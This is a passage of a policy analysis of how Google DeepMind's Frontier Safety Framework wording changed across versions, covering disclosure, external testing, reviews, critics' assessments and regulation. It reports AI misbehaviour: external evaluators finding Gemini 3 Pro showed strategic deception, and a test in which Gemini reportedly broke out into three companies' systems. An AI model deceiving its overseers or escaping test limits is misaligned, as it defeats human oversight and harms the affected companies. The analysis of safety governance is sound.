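Even then, Google only aims to share "relevant information", and it sets no deadline. The information "may include" test results and plans for safeguards, but only "where appropriate", and subject to confidentiality, security and Google's commercial interests. Some of these limits are sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon is itself dangerous, and Google shouldn't send it to an office that can't keep it secure.

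The second condition narrows the aim most. Suppose Heron reaches the cyber CCL during training. Google could say that the model poses no material risk to the public yet, because nobody outside the company can use it. Google then adds safeguards, and the governance function accepts the remaining risk and allows the release. Google can then call the risk mitigated. A model capable of helping with severe cyber attacks would have reached the market without Google ever clearly having to aim to tell a government about it.

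The aim would apply more clearly if something went wrong, for example if thieves stole Heron's weights or users found a reliable way around its safeguards. A government would want to know about that, but an earlier warning would have been more useful, while there was still time to protect hospitals and power stations. In version 1.0, Google was considering alerts "when, for example, evaluation thresholds are met", which would usually have come before the model reached a CCL. The later aim is firmer than this, but Google tied it to an event that would happen much later.

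In version 2.0, Google aimed to share information where this would help "the development of safe AI". Telling a government about the theft of Heron's weights would help it defend its computers, but would hardly help anyone develop safe AI. In version 3.0, Google made a small edit, changing the purpose to the "safety of frontier AI", which covers such a warning much better.

Version 3.1 also removed one danger, stealthy models, from the disclosure clause. Google turned its CCL for these models into a TCL but did not extend the clause to TCLs. Reaching this level could trigger the aim to disclose under version 2.0, if the other conditions held, but not under version 3.1. Google may not have intended this, because the change results from the new label and not from an edit to the clause. Any legal duty to report would apply separately.

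Since version 2.0, Google has said that it "may also consider disclosing information" to parties other than governments. This wording does not commit Google to disclosing anything to them, or even to considering it.

### What part do outside evaluators have?

An outside evaluator can find dangers that a company's own testers miss, and has less reason to want the launch to go ahead. In version 1.0, Google said only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties. In version 2.0, it said it "may use additional external evaluators to test a model for relevant capabilities" if it needed their expertise to judge how close the model was to a CCL. The word "may" left the decision to Google, but the new text did specify what the evaluators would do and when Google might want them.

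From version 3.0 onwards, Google lists "reviewing" external evaluations among the further analysis that it conducts "as appropriate". "We conduct" is firmer than "we may use", but it applies to a different task. Google could review an evaluation by reading the results of a test that somebody else chose to run. It no longer says that it might ask outsiders to test a model's dangerous capabilities. It says separately that, where appropriate, it "may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments". Google removed the second "appropriate" in version 3.1, but this did not make the wording firmer.

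Google does not say in any version how much time outside evaluators would get, whether they could test a model without its safeguards, or whether they could publish what they found. These details largely determine how useful an outside test is. An evaluator who gets three days with the finished product may learn that its refusals work but not what the model could do without them.

Google does more external testing than the Framework requires. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent external safety testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The capability assessments for loss of control have no such section, though an earlier section of the report covers outside testing in general. This is good evidence that Google values outside testing, but Google could stop after Argon without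 violating the Framework.

### A yearly update becomes a yearly review

In versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google promised to review the Framework "periodically" and to "publish substantive revisions as appropriate". In version 3.0, Google wrote that the Framework "will be updated at least once a year", or sooner if Google had reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, had been "materially undermined". Google dropped the sentence about publishing revisions, though people would reasonably expect an update to a public document to be public.

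Google also said the yearly process would include "an assessment of our adherence to the Framework". This partly replaced the AGI Safety Council's periodic review in version 2.0. The new assessment has a minimum frequency, which the earlier review lacked, but Google no longer says who carries it out. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result, and Google doesn't commit to publishing it.

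Google says that after the assessment it "may" update its risk domains and capability levels, or its approaches to testing and mitigation. These are sensible responses if the Framework has become outdated. But if the assessment finds that Google released a model without the required approval, the text doesn't need to change. Google would need to deal with the release and prevent it from happening again, and it doesn't mention doing either.

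In version 3.1, Google changed "updated at least once a year" to "reviewed at least once a year". Outsiders can check whether an update happened because it produces a new, dated PDF, but a review can happen entirely inside the company. If Google publishes nothing by 17 April 2027, a year after version 3.1, it will have missed the deadline implied by the old wording but may still have met the new commitment.

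The old wording was a limited safeguard, since Google could have met it with trivial corrections and it did not require updates to improve the Framework. But it would have made Google reissue the text every year, giving critics a new version to compare with the old one.

The edit has a good innocent explanation. In version 3.0, Google said the Framework "will" be updated every year, but also that Google "may" make updates after the yearly assessment. If the assessment found nothing to change, Google could not easily follow both sentences. Changing "updated" to "reviewed" removes the conflict and matches the introduction, where Google says it will review the Framework periodically.

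A less charitable explanation is that Google wanted to avoid a deadline that outsiders could enforce by complaining. The deadline put little pressure on Google at the time, because each new version had come out within nine months of the one before, but Google might have expected to slow down later. The text directly supports only the innocent explanation, though we can't tell from it what its writers expected. The edit weakened the commitment whichever explanation is right.

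### The gaps in the change log

None of the six entries in version 3.1's change log mentions that Google changed "updated" to "reviewed" or deleted "for example" from its criteria for accepting a model's risk. The entry about "more detail on our risk management process" might loosely cover the criteria, but the deletion added no detail. No entry covers the part of the document that contains the yearly review.

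Google did not mention two of its changes. It replaced "updated" with "reviewed", which loosened a commitment, and deleted "for example", which tightened one. The second omission doesn't fit well with the suspicion that Google listed only the changes that made it look good, because mentioning the tighter wording would have helped its image.

Carelessness, or a decision to list only the main changes, is a better explanation. Rijo noticed that the log refers to CBRN TCLs in the plural, although the document defines only one. Google doesn't claim the log is complete. The log is more informative than the one in version 3.0, which lists the earlier versions and their dates but no changes.

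Still, Google kept more careful records in version 2.0, where it logged even a repaired link under a heading for "corrections and non-substantive changes". By that standard, replacing the main verb in an undertaking deserved an entry. The rest of that sentence is identical in both versions, so somebody almost certainly changed the verb deliberately, not as a by-product of rewriting the passage.

Anthropic avoids most of this problem by publishing a redline, a copy with the changes marked, alongside each recent version of its policy. Nobody has to decide which edits are important enough to list, and readers don't have to guess why one is missing. Google must already have the files needed to do the same.

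## How have analysts and Google's staff read the changes?

Analysts have mostly welcomed what Google has added to the Framework, but have complained that the wording gives them little to hold the company to. They disagree most about how much the wording matters, because some judge Google by what it has promised and others by what they expect it to do.

### Version 1.0: "aim" a lot, "commit" never

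In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman observed in May 2024 that Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He wanted AI companies to make hard commitments, describe what they expected to do, and clearly distinguish the two. Google had only described its expectations, so he gave it little credit, although he found its testing plans reasonable. He also thought most of version 1.0 was too vague to commit to. Google could have promised to run its tests on schedule, but it couldn't promise safeguards for each danger level because it hadn't yet decided what they should be.

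He also criticized the framework's content. The thresholds seemed high to him because six of the seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) described abilities that he thought would be a very big deal in their own right. But he said nobody could call them too high without knowing which safeguards went with them. Another reader in the thread agreed that the framework was weak, and took the high thresholds as a hint that Google would add little protection before a model reached them.

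A senior member of Google DeepMind's staff, almost certainly Rohin Shah, replied in the same thread. Stein-Perlman credits one of the reply's points to "Rohin", and Google DeepMind later listed Shah among the developers of version 2.0. Shah did not dispute that the Framework lacked commitments. He wrote that Google preferred to "try it out for a while and iron out any issues", because the science was at an early stage and best practice would have to change. He added that Google was already running dangerous-capability tests without having promised to, and had published results for Gemini 1.5. He was also glad that the leadership of Google and Google DeepMind "takes commitments seriously" and thinks carefully about which ones it is willing to make.

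This is a good defence of version 1.0, because a company that commits to a badly designed test must later either break the commitment or waste time on the test. But Stein-Perlman had asked for both kinds of statement, and Google could have committed to the tests it was already running while leaving the rest experimental. The defence is weaker for version 3.1, which came out almost two years later, because Google is very unlikely to still be trying out every sentence that says "as appropriate".

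If Google's leaders weigh each commitment, as Shah's remark suggests, then the omission of one is more likely to be deliberate than accidental. By the same reasoning, the firm sentences deserve more credit, such as the one allowing release "only after" approval.

Shah also clarified that "deployment" meant external deployment unless Google said otherwise, and that the three-month testing rule was meant to continue after release, which he admitted the text expressed poorly. He made these clarifications in a forum thread, and they did not amend the policy. In a second reply, Google staff accepted that the safeguards for models in use covered only misuse, which Google had addressed first because it seemed likely to appear first.

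The reply also suggests that Google was doing more than it had written down. Shah said the security section left out many measures, including an insider-threat programme and advanced red-teaming, because Google already had them, though he didn't personally know the details. Version 3.1 lists both kinds of measure among its examples of what "Security Level 2+" may include. Part of what looks like a tougher standard in 2026 may therefore describe work that Google was already doing in 2024.

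Mowshowitz was more generous about version 1.0, though he didn't think much better of its contents. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), he wrote that even a "highly incomplete and unambitious" framework was far better than none, because outsiders could then criticise the plans and help improve them. He and Stein-Perlman can both be right, since he was judging publication as a step forward and Stein-Perlman was asking what Google had bound itself to do.

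### Version 2.0: better content, but does the letter matter?

Mowshowitz considered version 2.0 good news overall. He liked the extra detail, the new sections on governance and disclosure, and the link between capability levels and security levels. He was especially pleased that Google had added deceptive alignment to the framework. He also preferred the new definition of accelerated AI research, which used a doubling of overall progress and specified the comparison period.

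Besides the lost testing interval, he counted several steps back:

- Google had dropped autonomy as a separate risk area. He wanted it at least to test for the ability and think hard if a model had it.
- Google no longer listed preventing access to a model altogether as a separate level of protection. It considered this a natural extension of the new process, but he wanted it spelled out.
- Google mentioned red-teaming only after deployment, when he thought it belonged before deployment as well.
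- Some of the new danger levels seemed higher than the old ones, and Google left it unclear what it was comparing a model with.

The last complaint matters because the choice of baseline can determine whether a model reaches the danger level. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI, and a model reaches the level if it cuts that cost by a factor of ten. One company releases a model that cuts the cost to $300,000, and another follows with one that cuts it to $90,000. The second model reaches the level when compared with a world without AI, but it cuts the cost only by a factor of about three when compared with the best model already available. Under the latter comparison, attacks could become cheap without any model ever reaching the level. In a footnote to version 3.0, Google chose the safer comparison, a baseline without generative AI.

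Mowshowitz thought the spirit of a framework mattered more than its letter. He argued that none of the companies' frameworks would be worth much if the people involved tried only to satisfy the technical requirements. "They only work if people genuinely want to be safe," he wrote, and he thought Anthropic had a huge edge in this respect.

Mowshowitz gave low trust as his reason for wanting hard commitments on testing. That demand seems to conflict with his emphasis on good intentions, but outsiders can't see a company's intentions, and they can sometimes check a number it has committed to. Written commitments therefore matter most to readers who aren't sure of the company's intentions. A company that means well also loses little by writing down what it was going to do anyway.

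The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, was much harsher. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* covers five companies' documents, including version 2.0, and argues that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, that their stated mechanisms leave dangerous gaps, and that their communication hides the hard problems. Firmer verbs would do little to answer this criticism, because changing every "may" in version 2.0 to "will" would commit Google to a plan that MIRI considers inadequate.

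### Version 3.0: a score of 20%

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed assessment of version 3.0 in their study for SaferAI, first released in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they took from an earlier SaferAI-led proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Each criterion gets a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 50% if it addresses the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Discretionary wording lowers the mark. Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The criteria carry different weights within four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

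| Area | Google | Median company | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 27% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 11% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Google came fifth. It did well on covering a wide range of risks and on matching security levels to capability levels. It got only 10% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because it never says what "heightened risk of severe harm" means. In governance, it scored zero on naming the people responsible for each risk, having a management risk committee and having an executive risk officer.

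The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues say they may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so the standard doesn't fully explain the low marks. On testing frequency, for example, the South Korean company Naver got 90% for a rule based on three months or a sixfold increase in performance, while Google got 10% after dropping the very similar figures it had used in version 1.0.

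Stelling and colleagues also compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and listed five changes that lowered Google's marks. Three were the looser rule on updating safety cases, the missing council names and the new weight given to rivals' models. The other two were losses of detail. Google replaced a list of what it would monitor after release, including attempted misuse and results from further testing, with the general term "post-market monitoring". It also made several danger levels less precise. For AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates became "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

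These criticisms are fair, but the list includes only changes for the worse. In the same version, Google removed the condition that let its adoption of the whole Framework depend on its rivals, and extended its release rule to every external deployment of a model at a CCL for misuse. The evidence supports Stelling and colleagues' conclusion that some commitments weakened without clear justification, but it doesn't show that version 3.0 was weaker overall.

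The overall score is also a poor measure of how the wording changed. Naming the three councils counted towards a criterion worth less than 1% of the total, so even a large change in that mark would barely change Google's score. Some marks differ between the main text and the appendix. For monitoring whether safeguards still work, Google gets 75% in one and 50% in the other, which changes the overall score by half a percentage point.

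Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They accept that flexibility may be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but they think current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to letting outsiders hold those companies responsible. This view fits Shah's account of version 1.0 as something to try out.

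They acknowledge the study's main limits. They scored what companies wrote rather than what those companies did, and checked whether a process was present without assessing its quality. The scoring also required judgment. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study stops at version 3.0, so the 20% score doesn't apply to the current text.

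### Did Meta really do better than Google?

Meta scored 21% in the SaferAI study, one point more than Google. Mowshowitz, however, reviewed Meta's framework alongside version 2.0 and thought Meta had essentially admitted to not having one. Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's index, which uses 33 indicators of companies' wider safety practices, also rated Google above Meta.

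Stelling and colleagues say they graded only explicit commitments in the frameworks. Meta said more about how it would model threats and monitor released models, while Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also count safety research and the reports companies publish about their models, among other things, so Google could earn credit for work it hadn't promised to do.

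The two companies' rules for stopping development show why the ranking depends so much on the method. A firmly worded promise that rarely applies can earn a better mark than a weaker one that covers more cases. Meta clearly commits to stopping if its safeguards fail, which earned it one of the highest marks on that criterion. But the promise applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could continue if another company's model posed the same danger. Mowshowitz gave the promise little weight because Meta had so many ways to decide that a threat didn't count.

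METR avoids the ranking problem because it describes what the policies have in common and doesn't grade them. It counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting development, while SaferAI gave Google no more than 25% for its policy on the same subject. These findings don't really conflict, because METR recorded whether a policy covered the subject, and SaferAI also judged how clearly the policy bound the company.

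The one-point gap between Google and Meta shouldn't carry much weight, because the discrepancy over monitoring safeguards alone is worth half a point. The more useful result is that Meta, which has weaker safety practices according to two other ratings, can match Google in its written commitments.

### Version 3.1: a "meaningful improvement"

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analyst at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, called the latest version a "meaningful improvement". The analyst's main reasons concern its content. The framework now recommends higher security for misuse risks, and its new Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) let Google deal with some risks before they become severe. The analyst thought other companies should consider copying the TCLs. The analyst also tentatively welcomed Google keeping a single framework, when Anthropic and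 OpenAI had published separate documents to meet legal requirements.

The criticisms are mostly about what the wording doesn't specify. The analyst wanted to know who could block a release, what would happen if internal teams disagreed, and when outside experts would be involved. Anthropic had promised to publish regular risk reports and, under certain conditions, to seek external review of them, but Google had made no similar promise.

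One criticism is that the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers "significant" harm and the CCL covers "severe" harm, but Google doesn't explain the difference. Suppose a model could help a small group carry out a chemical attack that killed 50 people. The model could go on sale without a safety case if Google called that harm significant, but would need one if Google called it severe. The new level is useful only if Google draws that line sensibly, and readers can't tell whether it does.

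This verdict is compatible with SaferAI's. The analyst assessed whether version 3.1 improved on version 3.0, and a framework can improve while remaining far below the standard of the nuclear industry. The two also agree that governance is the weakest part. SaferAI gave Google its lowest score there for version 3.0, and the analyst found the new governance section thin.

### Readers make soft wording firmer

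The GovAI analyst wrote in the subtitle that Google "commits" to a security standard that Google only recommends. Someone who read only the subtitle could mistakenly credit Google with promising that protection, or later accuse it of breaking the promise.

METR's summary similarly says that developers "have committed to" protocols for handling severe risks. This wording is easier to defend because it describes a group of companies, many of which made formal commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. It would be too strong as a description of the Framework's own language.

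Mowshowitz made a less obvious version of the same mistake. He praised Google for intending to tell governments about a dangerous model even if it had since dealt with the risk, but version 2.0 stated that aim only for an "unmitigated" risk. He also accepted that Google had no safeguard yet for the stealthiest models, so long as it was committing to stop if it built such a model before finding one. Google had made no such commitment, and had said only that a response plan "may involve" a pause.

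Critics, by contrast, can exaggerate the framework's wording. Stelling and colleagues attribute to version 3.0 a quotation about using "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions", but Google didn't write that. It only listed rivals' weaker safeguards among the things it considers when judging a model's risk. The paraphrase reasonably describes where Google's argument could lead, but it makes a consideration sound like a formal permission.

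All of these readers know the subject well, and none of their mistakes seems dishonest. Inaccurate summaries can help or hurt Google, depending on whether they are more or less favorable than the text. Google could prevent most of the confusion by marking which sentences are commitments, as Stein-Perlman asked it to do in 2024.

### Does vague wording mean a vague plan?

MIRI argues that the gaps in the companies' public strategies usually reflect real inadequacies in their plans. Stelling and colleagues are more cautious. They say their method could underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it, or overrate one that promises a lot and doesn't follow through. They argue that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits.

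For security, the cautious view looks right. Shah replied that version 1.0 included so little about security because Google had left out measures it already used. Outsiders can't confirm this, but it is a plausible reason for the text to cover less than Google planned to do.

MIRI has the better case on models that work against their makers. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google listed only future work for the stealthiest models. The text had little detail because Google had no detailed plan. Mowshowitz thought it better to admit this than to pretend, and the admission also partly answers MIRI's charge that companies hide the hard problems. But in version 3.1, Google removed both the admission and the danger level for these models.

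## Have the words been used to hold Google to account in public?

Critics have publicly tried to hold Google to account, but in the best-known case campaigners cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had joined at the AI Seoul Summit, rather than the Framework. They did so after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. The Framework would have helped them less, because Google has not promised in version 2.0 or any later version to publish its test results.

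### What Google signed in Seoul

The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, four days after Google published version 1.0. The UK government listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind". The commitments are voluntary, but their verbs are mostly firmer than the Framework's.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Companies "will" set out when severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | Google defines capability levels at which models "may pose heightened risk" |
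| Stopping development | Companies "commit not to develop or deploy" a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds | No mention of a pause |
| Release | Companies will set out processes "they intend to follow" | External deployments "take place only after" approval |
| Public reporting | Companies will "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments | None promised |
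| Outside testers | Companies will "explain how, if at all" outsiders are involved | Google "may engage" outsiders |
| Changes of approach | Companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons" | Google "may change our approach over time" |

The Framework and the Seoul commitments differ most on development. In Seoul, Google committed "in the extreme" not to build a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below set thresholds. The Framework never uses the word "commit", and version 3.0 removed its mention of a pause. The Seoul text therefore better supports the argument that Google must stop work on a model it can't make safe, but Google still sets the thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are enough.

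The Framework is firmer than the Seoul text on releases. The Seoul text lets each company design its own process, and the Framework's wording, "take place only after", sets a strict one for models that have reached a capability level.

Critics of the Framework could have used the clause about changes, in which Google agreed in Seoul to give its reasons when its approach changed. Google dropped the sixfold testing interval and the sentence about pausing without explaining either. Both probably count as changes of approach, though a small edit probably wouldn't. Google could answer that it announced each version in a public post, but that wouldn't explain any change the post left out.

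### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported most of the dates in the dispute.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report |
| 3 April | Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the label explained the missing report |
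| 16 April | Google published a short model card (six pages by one count, eight by another) |
| 28 April | Google added 17 pages with the results of specific tests |
| Late June | Google published a longer report |
| 29 August | UK parliamentarians published an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments |

The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which carries 63 names, though the press reported 60. The signatories, who include members of the devolved legislatures as well as Westminster, accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They based their case on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, which covers explaining how outsiders take part in assessing risks. They complained that Google had published no report when it released the model, that the later model card lacked substance about external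 testing, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the UK institute and others "as part of our development process". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The UK institute received the model only after its public release on 25 March, so the institute's checks could have been part of the development process only if development continued after hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

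The letter's signatories wrote that only a minimal model card had appeared a month after the release, which was slightly unfair about the timing. The card came after 22 days, and Google added detailed results 12 days later. The signatories were right that the additions did not identify the outside testers. According to TIME, Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is less clear than either side suggested. Google agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, but did not explicitly agree to do so for every model or to name each tester, so a general account of its methods might have been enough. Still, Google did not answer a direct question about a government tester until August, and its earlier refusal is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency.

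The press described the promise as firmer than it was, as other readers have done with the Framework. Both articles say companies pledged to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments. In the Seoul text, that phrase covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Risk assessments fall under a separate promise of public transparency, which exempts sensitive commercial information.

### Was an experimental model deployed?

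Doshi defended Google by saying that it released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product. She added that Google had already run safety tests. Waiting to publish makes some sense, because a report on an unfinished model may soon be out of date. But this release is hard to call limited, because Google had opened the model to all its free users days earlier.

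The parliamentarians answered that when anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

Their definition is better for safety purposes, because someone planning a cyber attack gets the same help from a model whether Google calls it experimental or finished. The Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail. That comparison goes too far, since Google said it had tested the model first. The public lacked the results of those tests.

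Even if Google had accepted that the model was deployed on 25 March, it could still have maintained that a report in April, or even June, was soon enough. The Seoul text doesn't define "deployment", and it makes deployment a deadline only for assessing risks, which Google said it had done. The promises about transparency have no deadline.

An older promise supported the complaint better. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art, as Fortune (2025) pointed out two weeks after the launch. Because that promise concerns public releases, calling the model "experimental" is a much weaker defence. Google had also said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it difficult to argue that the model fell outside the promise.

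Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was "generally available", with one such report per model family. Because Google decides when a model becomes generally available, it also decides when that report is due.

Other companies also reported late. TIME noted that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4. PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

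### The same release under versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 3.0 came out 24 days after the letter, so the dispute is a useful test of the change in wording.

| Question | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Did this release need approval of a safety case? | No, because the model had not reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) | No, for the same reason |
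| Would it have needed approval if the model had reached the cyber CCL? | Arguably not, because of the "experimental" label | Yes |
| Did Google have to assess the model for this release? | Not clearly; it intended to test "regularly" | Yes |
| Did Google have to publish the results? | No | No |

The release condition would not have delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro under either version. The model crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, so version 2.0 called for an approved response plan. Google tested more often and deployed safeguards faster, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). But version 2.0 did not require Google to finish the plan before releasing the model.

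The new wording matters more for the release in the second row. Doshi had described it as a step before the production launch. The "general availability" clause in version 2.0 allowed for that kind of label, but under version 3.0 the label would have made no difference.

This met much of the parliamentarians' first demand. There is no evidence that the letter caused the change, and a policy of this length was probably well advanced by late August. Shah had also already given "deployment" this meaning in a 2024 forum reply. The other two demands had no effect on the text. Neither version 3.0 nor 3.1 has a timetable for safety reports or a promise to name outside testers.

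### What Google reports about its own compliance

Google now publishes long reports describing how it applied the Framework to particular models. The verbs in these reports are firmer than the Framework's because Google is describing what it has already done. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind linked several of these statements to version 3.0 of the Framework.

| What version 3.0 calls for | What Google reported | What a reader can check |
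|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment for the first external deployment | "In line with our FSF v3, we conducted a structured risk assessment process" | Methods and many scores, some of them from an earlier version of the model |
| Treating a model below every CCL as an acceptable risk | "We deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment" | That the conclusion follows, but not the expert judgment that the model was below every CCL |
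| Further analysis when a model crosses an alert threshold | The model crossed the cyber threshold but not the CCL | The scores behind both findings |
| Reviewing external evaluations "as appropriate" | Google reviewed the findings "carefully" | Short summaries of what the testers found |

Google used the cautious phrase "in line with", which links its actions to the Framework but doesn't mean that it followed every sentence. Google also repeated the qualifier "as appropriate" in its account of the assessment. A statement like "we met each requirement of section 1.3" would have been easier to prove wrong.

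The report also has a rule that is missing from version 3.0. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards "accordingly". The rule is sensible, since the evidence will often be unclear, but critics could hold Google to it more easily if it were in the policy rather than in a report on one model.

Google also reported some unflattering results. The external evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth (it solved one of four challenges) and at understanding its own situation (three of eleven). Version 3.0 did not require Google to publish any of this.

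In the results for each danger, however, Google referred to the outsiders only as "third party evaluator(s)". Three months earlier, the parliamentarians had asked Google to name the outside evaluators for every release. Readers can judge a finding better when they know who made it, how long the evaluators had and whether they depend on Google for work.

Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that visitors can see "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports. Yet in the report, Google called its results on the newest cyber tests preliminary and said it hoped to publish more details later. In the same section, it said it would keep deploying safeguards that "substantially reduce the risk posed", but didn't list them.

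### Eleven challenges out of twelve

The cyber results show how much a reader can learn from the published figures. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro twelve hard hacking challenges, set at the level of an experienced professional. Each tested a single task, such as writing an exploit for a known weakness. The model solved eleven, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and its score put it above the alert threshold.

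Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, which might involve scouting a network, breaking in, mapping what is there and breaking in again. The model completed none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL.

Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. This is cautious, because a real attacker can also keep trying. But a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200, so two models' scores are comparable only if Google gave them similar numbers of attempts.

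The model solved two of the eleven challenges in a way the designers had not intended. Google was also cautious here, and counted both as solved after its experts decided that the model could probably have solved them as intended.

The figures make the conclusion plausible, since a model that fails all 13 realistic attacks doesn't look ready to transform high-impact cyber crime, but they don't show where the alert threshold lies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also crossed a cyber threshold, although the Gemini 2.5 models solved only six of the hard challenges. Google may have moved the threshold when it adopted version 3.0, as it did for biological and chemical weapons.

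Google redefined the main cyber CCL in version 3.0. Under version 2.0, a model reached that level if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 replaced this test with one based on expected harm. The new definition is closer to what people care about, but a reader with Google's data could have checked the old one with arithmetic.

### Argon and Carbon

Later reports use the Framework's newer terms. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon included an overview of the model's assessment under the Framework. Google assessed the model separately against the CCL and the lower Tracked Capability Level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so readers can see which threshold a result concerns.

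Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Google made it available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Version 3.1 counts two models as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Carbon's name doesn't show whether this is true of Carbon and Argon. If it is, the two-part test for later versions applies to Carbon. Otherwise, Google must assess Carbon before its first external release. A model that Google advertises as its strongest, particularly at cybersecurity, ought to get a full assessment either way, but version 3.1 doesn't require Google to publish it.

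### When Gemini entered other companies' systems

In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported the story under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. A safety framework seems meant for incidents like this, but version 3.1 has few sentences that a critic could use to hold Google to account.

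The release condition doesn't apply, because a test that escapes its limits is not a release to anyone outside Google. The aim to inform governments applies only if a model has reached a CCL. The cyber CCL is defined by how much a model adds to the harm from serious attacks, so breaking into three companies would be evidence about the model's abilities but wouldn't prove that it had reached that level.

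In version 3.1, Google says it will "strive to learn" from its monitoring of models in use, including incidents related to the Framework's risk areas, and that it "may" update its risk assessments and safeguards as a result. The verbs are weak. Both statements also concern monitoring after release, so Google could argue that they don't cover a model still in testing.

The most useful sentence for a critic calls for an early review if Google has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. A model that got out of its tests and into other companies' computers is a good reason to ask whether the testing rules are adequate. But Google could carry out that review in private, and the Framework does not require it to tell the affected companies what it found.

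## Can a regulator or a court hold Google to the wording?

Regulators and courts can hold Google to the wording to some extent. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI companies for breaking their own published safety frameworks. The European Union has separate rules for the most capable models, and older American laws against misleading the public also apply. These laws are most effective when a sentence states a fact or sets a condition, and much less effective when it expresses an aim or a recommendation. However, the European rules put some duties on Google whatever it writes in the Framework.

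### California can fine a company for breaking its own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) puts its strictest duties on companies with yearly revenues above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

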